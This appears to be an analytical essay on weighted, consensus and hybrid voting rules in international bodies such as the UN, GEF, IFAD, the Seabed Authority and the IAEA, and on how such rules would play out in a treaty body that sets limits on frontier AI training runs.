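In August 1985 the US Congress adopted an amendment by Republican senator Nancy Kassebaum to a State Department funding law. The United States was then required to pay 25% of the UN's regular budget. Under the amendment it would pay no more than 20% until members had votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions. Congress applied the same condition to the UN's specialised agencies.

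Many in Congress objected that a majority of members who paid very little could approve budgets that the main contributors opposed, and they demanded votes weighted purely by contribution. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000), which discusses the amendment as a conflict between large and small states, gives a practical reason for such votes. Without them, large states may take part less or use their influence behind the scenes to undo the group's decisions.

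In December 1986, with the UN short of money, the General Assembly changed its budget procedure. The Secretary-General would propose an overall spending level in advance, and a committee of member states would try to agree on it by consensus. The Assembly kept one vote per member but promised to seek the broadest possible agreement. Weighted votes would have required an amendment to the UN Charter, and most of the members whose approval was needed would have lost voting power. In 1987 the US Congress dropped its demand for weighted votes and made full payment of US dues depend on whether the UN followed the new procedure. President Ronald Reagan announced in September 1988 that the United States would release withheld dues, though large arrears remained.

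Consensus gave the United States more power to block a budget than the weighted votes it had asked for would have. Budgetary questions need a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, so under weighted voting a state would need more than a third of the votes to stop a budget. With 25%, the United States would have needed an ally such as Japan, which paid about 11%. Under consensus it could object alone. But so could a small contributor such as Barbados, and the United States gained no power to pass a budget that others opposed.

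Consensus put countries that wanted the UN to spend more at a disadvantage. From 1994 to 2001 the regular budget stayed at about $2.5 billion for each two-year period. The procedure was not the only cause, since the US Congress was also withholding money over other demands. Still, when members disagree about whether to spend more, a rule that requires everyone's agreement helps the side that wants less.

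The new arrangement was a practice that no state had a right to insist on. In December 2007 the Assembly approved the next budget by 142 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. Like many of the organisations that Lockwood Payton (2010) describes, the Assembly had kept its formal voting rules alongside consensus, so a state that objected too often could still be outvoted.

The episode supports part of what each side says. A state that paid a quarter of the costs refused to be outvoted on them, as supporters of weighted votes would expect. But the other members rejected unequal votes even when the UN was close to running out of money. The compromise protected the largest contributor and left every state's vote formally equal.

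### From UN budgets to training limits

The bargaining over the UN budget was about money, which members can divide. When the United States paid 20% instead of 25%, the UN lost a twentieth of its regular income, which it could cover by making cuts or borrowing. But a limit on frontier training that covered 95% of the world's developers would still miss the most dangerous models if the other 5% included the leading American laboratories. Frontier states could therefore demand more in return for their cooperation than the largest payer could in 1985.

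Delays that are tolerable in a lending body may also be unacceptable in a body meant to prevent catastrophes. The UN took 16 months after the Kassebaum Amendment to adopt a new budget procedure, and it kept working in the meantime. The IMF's 2010 quota reform waited five years for approval by the US Congress, which was unfair to China but did not cause a disaster. If an AI body took 16 months to agree on how to respond to a dangerous model, the company might have released several successors by then.

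As with the UN budget, the effect of requiring consensus on a training limit depends largely on what happens when members fail to agree. If companies may train whatever they like until members adopt a limit, consensus favours the frontier states, just as it favoured the member that wanted a smaller budget. If a treaty instead barred training runs above a certain size until members approved them, consensus would favour cautious states, because any one of them could hold up a run.

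Until 1995, a state that lost a trade dispute under the GATT could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Under the World Trade Organization, which began that year, a ruling is adopted automatically unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This made rulings much harder to avoid, but members still appoint the judges of the WTO's appeals body by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. A losing state could then avoid a ruling by appealing to a body that could not meet.

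## Compromise voting rules

Governments that could not agree on equal or weighted votes have often combined the two. Some organisations count votes twice, once by state and once by contribution, and require a majority both times. Others split power equally between groups of states, let each group block a decision, or reserve governing board seats for particular countries. These rules have operated for decades in fields from farm aid to nuclear inspection.

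### A majority of states and a majority of money

The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Its Council has 32 members, each representing one or more participating states. Sixteen come from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and 2 from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Under the facility's founding instrument, which governments accepted in 1994, the Council decides by consensus. If every practicable effort to reach consensus fails, any member may demand a formal vote. A proposal then needs the support of states that make up at least 60% of all participants and have given at least 60% of all contributions. States that make up more than 40% of participants, or have given more than 40% of contributions, can therefore block it.

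The percentages refer to all participants, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Contributions are cumulative from the pilot phase of the early 1990s, so a new donor gains votes slowly and an old one keeps its votes after it stops paying. A Council member who represents several countries may cast each country's votes separately, which lets a small country disagree with the rest of its group.

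The second count can also be based on population. Forethought explains that in the Council of the European Union, a proposal from the European Commission normally needs the support of 55% of member states, together containing 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must vote against a proposal to block it on population grounds, so the three largest cannot do so alone.

### Groups with equal power

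The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, pays developing countries to give up the chemicals that damage it. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its Executive Committee, and the two groups take turns chairing it. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*, the committee decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise a decision needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in each group.

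If all 14 members vote, a Multilateral Fund decision needs ten votes, including at least four from the seven donors and four from the seven recipients. Four members of either group can therefore block a project that the whole other group wants. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the rule is meant to keep either side from dominating the Fund. But it balances power only over money the Fund already has, because the Fund needs new money every three years and donors can always promise less.

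The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that lends to poor farmers, originally divided its votes equally among three categories of members: industrial countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. From 1977 to 1997, each category had 600 of the Governing Council's 1,800 votes and distributed them among its members in its own way. The developing countries gave every member the same number. The industrial countries distributed only 17.5% of their votes equally and the oil exporters 25%, and both allotted the rest by contribution (Wolfrum 1995, *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*).

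With equal blocs of votes, two categories voting together had 1,200 votes, exactly two-thirds of the total, and could outvote the third even on most of the important matters. The third could still block a decision by staying away, because a meeting was valid only if half the votes in each category were present. The amended text in the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, drops that attendance requirement.

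IFAD's three-way split probably failed because it assumed that the oil exporters would remain large donors. They provided roughly two-fifths of the agency's first billion dollars, but their payments shrank when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s. They still held a third of the votes, while the industrial countries paid most of the bill with the same 600 votes as before. Members could not easily correct this by reclassifying countries, because the original agreement, quoted in IFAD (2015), let a country change category only with its own consent and a two-thirds majority.

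Since 1997 IFAD has given every member some equal votes and further votes based on what it has paid. Developing countries have kept a guaranteed third of the votes, but the oil exporters lost theirs, which no longer matched their contributions. Formal votes have hardly mattered under either system. By IFAD's count, the Governing Council made only one or two decisions without consensus in the fund's first 28 years, and the Executive Board made none.

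### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the deep ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave it an Assembly of all members and a Council of 36, with one vote per member in each. Most important decisions in the Council needed a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. Wolfrum, a German law professor, estimated that developing countries would hold 22 to 25 Council seats, which could be enough for a two-thirds majority on their own.

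The United States voted against the Convention. Its delegation complained that the Authority did not give a proportionate voice to the nations its decisions would affect most. The original text also capped production. If a review conference held 15 years after mining began could not reach agreement within five years, three-quarters of the member states could amend the mining rules, and the amendments would bind every member, including those that voted against them. For the United States, joining therefore meant accepting future rules it could not foresee or block.

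By the early 1990s few industrial countries had ratified the Convention. The General Assembly adopted a revision in 1994, and the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) gives its motive as a wish for universal participation and "appropriate representation". The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) prints the old and new rules side by side. The revision removed the production ceiling and the review conference's power to amend by majority. It also divided the 36 seats as follows:

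| Seats | Who holds them | Chamber for voting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals | Consumers |
| 4 | States with the largest investments in seabed mining | Investors |
| 4 | Large exporters of the minerals, at least two of them developing countries | Exporters |
| 6 | Developing countries with special interests, such as island or landlocked states | Developing countries |
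| 18 | States elected to balance the regions | Developing countries among them join that chamber; the rest have none |

The Council tries for consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority and must not be "opposed by a majority in any one of the chambers". Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision, and so can three consumers or three exporters. The developing countries need about eleven votes to block one, because their chamber is much larger. A rich country that belongs to none of the chambers needs twelve allies.

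The revision guarantees a consumer seat, if it wants one, to the state that had the largest economy on 16 November 1994, the day the Convention came into force, which describes the United States without naming it. Wolfrum compares this to a permanent seat on the Security Council because the guarantee holds even if the world economy later changes.

The United States still has not joined. Forethought says this is because the country wanted weighted votes and did not get them, but that explanation fits 1982 better than the years since. President Bill Clinton accepted the revised rules and sent the treaty to the Senate in 1994. Senate approval needs two-thirds of the senators voting, and 34 senators, enough to defeat the treaty, declared their opposition in 2012. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas the Authority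 regards as its own.

The developing countries gave up a good deal and still did not get the member they had most wanted. But nearly all the other industrial countries, including Germany, Japan and Britain, joined within a few years of the revision. A hybrid rule can bring in hesitant governments that have no better alternative. A state that can act alone may still prefer to do so. Its president's acceptance of a voting rule also does not commit its legislature.

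### Reserved seats at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model that Støre suggested for AI, reserves board seats for technically advanced states instead of giving them extra votes. Its Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. The General Conference, where every member state sits, elects 22 of them. Under Article VI of the agency's statute, the outgoing Board picks the other 13, first the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and then the most advanced country in each region that has none of the ten.

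Most of the Board's decisions need a simple majority, so the 13 cannot pass anything without at least five elected members if everyone votes. Together, the 13 can block the budget and the appointment of the Director General, which need two-thirds. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia, which both hold reserved seats, were outvoted. But the Board can only report such a breach to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

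Reserved seats guarantee the leading states a voice on the IAEA Board, but other members can still outvote them. The leading states have accepted this partly because enforcement happens elsewhere. The statute lets the Board decide which countries are most advanced, so a country that catches up can take a seat without a treaty amendment. Enlarging the Board does require an amendment, and the increase to 43 seats that the General Conference approved in 1999 had still not taken effect 25 years later.

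### One cap and six states

Suppose an AI body has three frontier members, the United States, China and Britain, and three other members, India, Nigeria and Barbados. China, India, Nigeria and Barbados propose a cap on the size of training runs, and the United States and Britain oppose it. Later the frontier members propose that only countries already hosting frontier models may license new ones, and the other three oppose that.

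GDP can serve as a proxy for contributions. The United States has about 52% of these six states' combined GDP, China 34%, India and Britain 7% each, Nigeria 0.4% and Barbados 0.01%. If computing capacity counts instead, the United States has at least 75% and China at most 17%, no matter how Britain and India divide the remainder. A proposal needs two-thirds to pass unless the table gives another threshold.

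| Rule | Cap on training runs | Licences for frontier hosts only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Passes, 4 of 6 | Fails, 3 of 6 |
| Votes by GDP | Fails, 41% | Passes, 93% |
| Votes by computing capacity | Fails, at most 25% | Passes, at least 90% |
| 60% of states and 60% of GDP (Global Environment Facility) | Fails on GDP | Fails on states |
| 55% of states and 65% of people (EU) | Passes, 67% and 88% | Fails, 50% and 51% |
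| Two-thirds, with a majority in each group (Multilateral Fund) | Fails, 1 of 3 in the frontier group | Fails, 0 of 3 in the other group |
| Two-thirds, with no chamber opposed (Seabed Authority) | Fails, frontier chamber opposed | Fails, other chamber opposed |
| Half the votes to each group (after IFAD) | Passes by GDP, 68%; fails by computing capacity, about 60% | Fails, 50% |
| Board of three reserved and two elected seats, simple majority (after the IAEA) | Passes, 3 to 2 | Passes, 3 to 2 |

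In the IFAD row, the frontier group divides 17.5% of its half of the votes equally and the rest by contribution, as the industrial countries did in IFAD. The other three states have equal shares. The IAEA row exaggerates the frontier group's weight by giving it three of five seats, whereas the IAEA reserves 13 of 35.

Under equal votes, the cap passes and the licensing rule fails. Weighting votes by GDP or computing capacity reverses both results. The environmental, ozone and seabed rules block both proposals, which supporters of hybrids want because neither group can then impose its plan on the other. The remaining three rules are less neutral. A second count by population helps the cap because China and India support it. Under the IFAD split, whether the cap passes depends on whether contributions are measured by GDP or computing capacity. The small board passes whatever three of its five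 members want.

The three rules that block both proposals also differ in how easily a frontier state can be overruled. If Britain changes its mind and supports the cap, two of the three frontier members are in favour, so the cap passes under the ozone and seabed rules and the United States is outvoted on its own industry. The environmental rule still blocks the cap, because the United States alone has more than 40% of the GDP. If Britain only abstains, the cap passes under the seabed rule, because one opponent out of three is not a majority of the chamber. It fails under the ozone rule, which requires a majority in favour, because the two frontier members still voting are split.

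Group membership can matter as much as how countries vote. If Britain sat with India, Nigeria and Barbados, and every country voted as in the table, the frontier chamber would contain only the United States and China. They would tie, neither chamber would have a majority against the cap, and it would pass under the seabed rule. At the Seabed Authority, the Assembly lists the countries that qualify for each group. Wolfrum found the criteria imprecise. It was unclear, for instance, whether a country needed 2% of world consumption of one mineral or an average of 2% across all of them. Defining a frontier state would be harder, because a country could qualify through its companies, its data centres or the models on sale in its territory.

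In a body of all 193 UN members, the United States would have 26% of the combined GDP and would need partners with about another 14% to block a decision under the environmental rule. Europe and Japan could supply that. If the second count were computing capacity instead of GDP, the United States could block a decision alone.

### What happens when nothing passes

After both proposals fail, companies go on training as before, which is what the United States and Britain wanted when they opposed the cap. Nigeria and Barbados avoid a licensing rule that would have affected them little, since they train no frontier models, but they still face the danger that led them to propose the cap. Of the three states outside the frontier group, only India gains much, because it stays free to build its own frontier models. Although each group has the same power to block, the status quo suits the United States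 and Britain far better than it suits Barbados.

Now suppose the treaty forbids training runs above a certain size unless members approve them. An American company applies. The United States and Britain vote yes, and the other four vote no because they still want limits. The application has two votes in six and 59% of the GDP, so it fails under equal votes, under votes by GDP and under all three rules that had blocked the cap. It succeeds only with votes by computing capacity, where the United States can approve it alone. No member's opinion or voting power has changed, but the rules that protected American companies from the cap now prevent them from training above that size.

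The frontier states could object that a default ban lets rivals obstruct them. China might vote against an American run to slow a competitor while citing caution, and Nigeria might withhold its approval until someone paid for it. A ban could also increase risk by delaying a run meant to make models safer. But the United States would have to accept the ban when it signed the treaty, which makes the choice of default one of the largest concessions available in the founding negotiations, perhaps larger than any plausible change in vote shares.

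The Seabed Authority's rule falls between these two. A commission of technical experts reviews each mining plan. If it recommends approval, the plan goes ahead unless the Council rejects it, normally within 60 days, by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investors can therefore save a plan that the rest of the Council opposes. If the commission does not recommend approval, the plan needs the majority the Council ordinarily requires for important decisions.

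In the six-state example, this rule would let the experts decide. If they approved the American run, its four opponents could not overturn the decision, because only one frontier member, China, would vote to reject the run. If they advised against it, the other chamber would block approval. The rule is attractive for technical questions, such as whether a company's safety tests are good enough, but it would also move the political struggle to the choice of experts. The Seabed Authority's Council elects the commission's members from government nominees, and the commission decides by simple majority.

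The history of that rule suggests that governments know how valuable a default is. Wolfrum notes that in 1982 developing countries accepted nearly automatic approval of mining plans only on condition that production would need a separate authorisation. The 1994 revision kept the automatic approval and abolished the authorisation. Another clause protects miners if the Council cannot agree on regulations. Once a country has asked for regulations, the Council has two years to finish them, and after that it must consider and provisionally approve a pending application even without them. Nauru made this request in 2021. The two years ran out in July 2023 without regulations, and many governments denied that the clause obliged them to approve anything.

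Governments could also limit how long a group can block a decision. In the first years of Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its AGI project, important decisions needed the support of the United States and of other members holding a further 12.5% of the votes, which meant some European support. After 60 days of disagreement on the budget, contracts or launches, the further share needed fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe. An AI body could forbid a large training run for 60 days unless members approved it, and then let it proceed unless they voted to stop it. Outsiders would have time to examine the plans and object in public, though a government determined to go ahead would only have to wait.

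Two proposals for AI forbid large training runs by default. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would need the joint project's approval to train models with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. A draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth as much. Approving a run is not on the Forethought treaty's list of major decisions, so it would take only a simple majority. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could approve its own companies' runs and reject everyone else's.

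### Different rules for different decisions

A single organisation can use several voting rules. The Seabed Authority's Council decides procedural questions by simple majority and most important ones by a two-thirds majority, provided no chamber opposes the decision. For mining plans the rule is reversed, so a plan that the experts recommend is approved unless the Council votes to reject it. Four matters require consensus, including how to share the profits and any amendment to the mining regime. Wolfrum considers these rules much more finely graded than those of similar organisations.

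An AI body could make the same distinctions. States could adopt principles with equal votes, since nobody has to obey them. Contributors could control the budget of a joint project under a double majority. Binding limits on training could need the consent of both chambers. Rivals have accepted a similar compromise in one joint project, the ITER fusion reactor in France. The United States, China, India and Russia each have about 9% of the votes and the EU has about 46%, but the budget, new members and many other matters need unanimity.

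Emergencies need a separate rule, because chambers are slow and can refuse to act. The Seabed Authority's Council may order a halt to mining to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Under the 1982 text, this took three-quarters of the Council, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless members confirmed it by consensus. The 1994 revision put these orders under the ordinary rule, so three of the four investors can now block them. The older idea looks better for AI. A fairly small majority, or the head of the secretariat, could order a short pause that expired unless both chambers extended it. The state concerned would risk a delay of weeks, which is much easier to accept than an open-ended ban.

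Splitting powers creates disputes over which category a decision belongs to. A rule that companies must let inspectors into data centres might count as a safety measure, a budget item or a change to the treaty. If members disagree about the category, the Seabed Authority's Council uses the stricter of the possible voting rules, unless members decide otherwise by the majority that rule requires. This protects members who oppose acting. Intelsat's later board let its chairman choose the category, and members could overrule the choice by a two-thirds vote. This was faster but made the chairman powerful.

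Two organs can also check each other. The Seabed Authority's Assembly, where every member has one vote, decides on the budget and the sharing of benefits, but only on the Council's recommendation. If the Assembly disagrees, it can only send the matter back, so small states can block a proposal but not replace it with their own. Wolfrum singles out this cooperation between the two organs as a model for other organisations, though he admits that it moved power from the organ of all members to smaller ones built around special interests.

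### Keeping vote shares up to date

IFAD recalculates votes whenever its members provide new money, roughly every three years. It creates 100 new votes for each $158 million contributed, according to IFAD's *Voting Rights*, and divides enough of them equally among members, as membership votes, to give developing countries a third of each batch. IFAD (2024) reports that the latest round produced about 864 votes, 43% of them membership votes. A donor that gives more gains votes without negotiation or the agreement of existing members.

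Votes earned through past contributions remain, however. In AI, where a country can double its computing capacity within a year or two, a cumulative count would favour whoever was ahead at the start. An annual count would follow the technology more closely but would reward building more data centres. A compromise would be to count contributions for a fixed period, such as five years.

A review date has little force unless the treaty states what happens if the review fails. The IMF reviews its quotas regularly, and when members disagree, the old shares remain. The Seabed Authority's Assembly must review how the regime works every five years, but since 1994 a majority has not been able to impose amendments based on that review. A stronger clause would make unequal shares expire on a set date. If members had not agreed on new shares by then, votes could revert to a formula written into the treaty,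 or to equality. The largest member would then have a reason to negotiate, which the IMF's largest member lacks.

Intelsat's interim arrangements of 1964 guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes. The definitive arrangements that replaced them in 1973 limited the American share to 40%, however much of the system the United States used. Forethought copies this sequence in its draft treaty, which is interim and requires members to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

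Forethought's version is weakest on timing. Forethought itself says that AGI could disempower countries that lack it, so those countries might have nothing left to bargain with five years later. The draft also does not specify which rules would apply if the talks failed. A review triggered by an earlier event, such as the first training run above a given size, would take place while countries like the Netherlands and South Korea still had some influence through the supply of chips.

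### Objections from both sides

Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project is the clearest recent AI proposal to use a hybrid rule. Major decisions need the support of two-thirds of the founding members and two-thirds of the votes. Unlike the Global Environment Facility, the plan includes only its nine founders in the state count. Of the six states in the example, only the United States and Britain are founders. Even if all six belonged to the project, China, India, Nigeria and Barbados could not affect the founders' count by supporting or opposing a cap.

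Supporters of equal votes have objected to such arrangements before. When developing countries first organised as a group in the 1960s, they opposed special places for particular interests because these privileged a few states. They later accepted parity between groups in IFAD and in the UN's industrial development agency, where their own group also had guaranteed power. They might accept chambers for AI on the same condition, which a second majority made up of rich founders does not meet.

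Frontier states would risk losing control of the pace of development. Four of the nine founders could hold up the release of a model while a competitor outside the project caught up, and Forethought itself lists falling behind through bureaucracy as a danger of any international project. The present US government would object to the body existing at all. A double majority based on computing capacity would give the United States a veto and might satisfy a later administration, but it would let one government block any safety rule. Chambers would avoid that only if the frontier group included states willing to vote against the United States.

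Wolfrum defends group voting by arguing that international rules take effect only if the states they affect have been involved and have endorsed them. He adds that it should not be possible to overrule any group. Seabed mining mainly affected states with money in the industry or minerals to sell. A dangerous AI model would also affect countries like Barbados, which would need a voting group of their own for the same reason the investors did.
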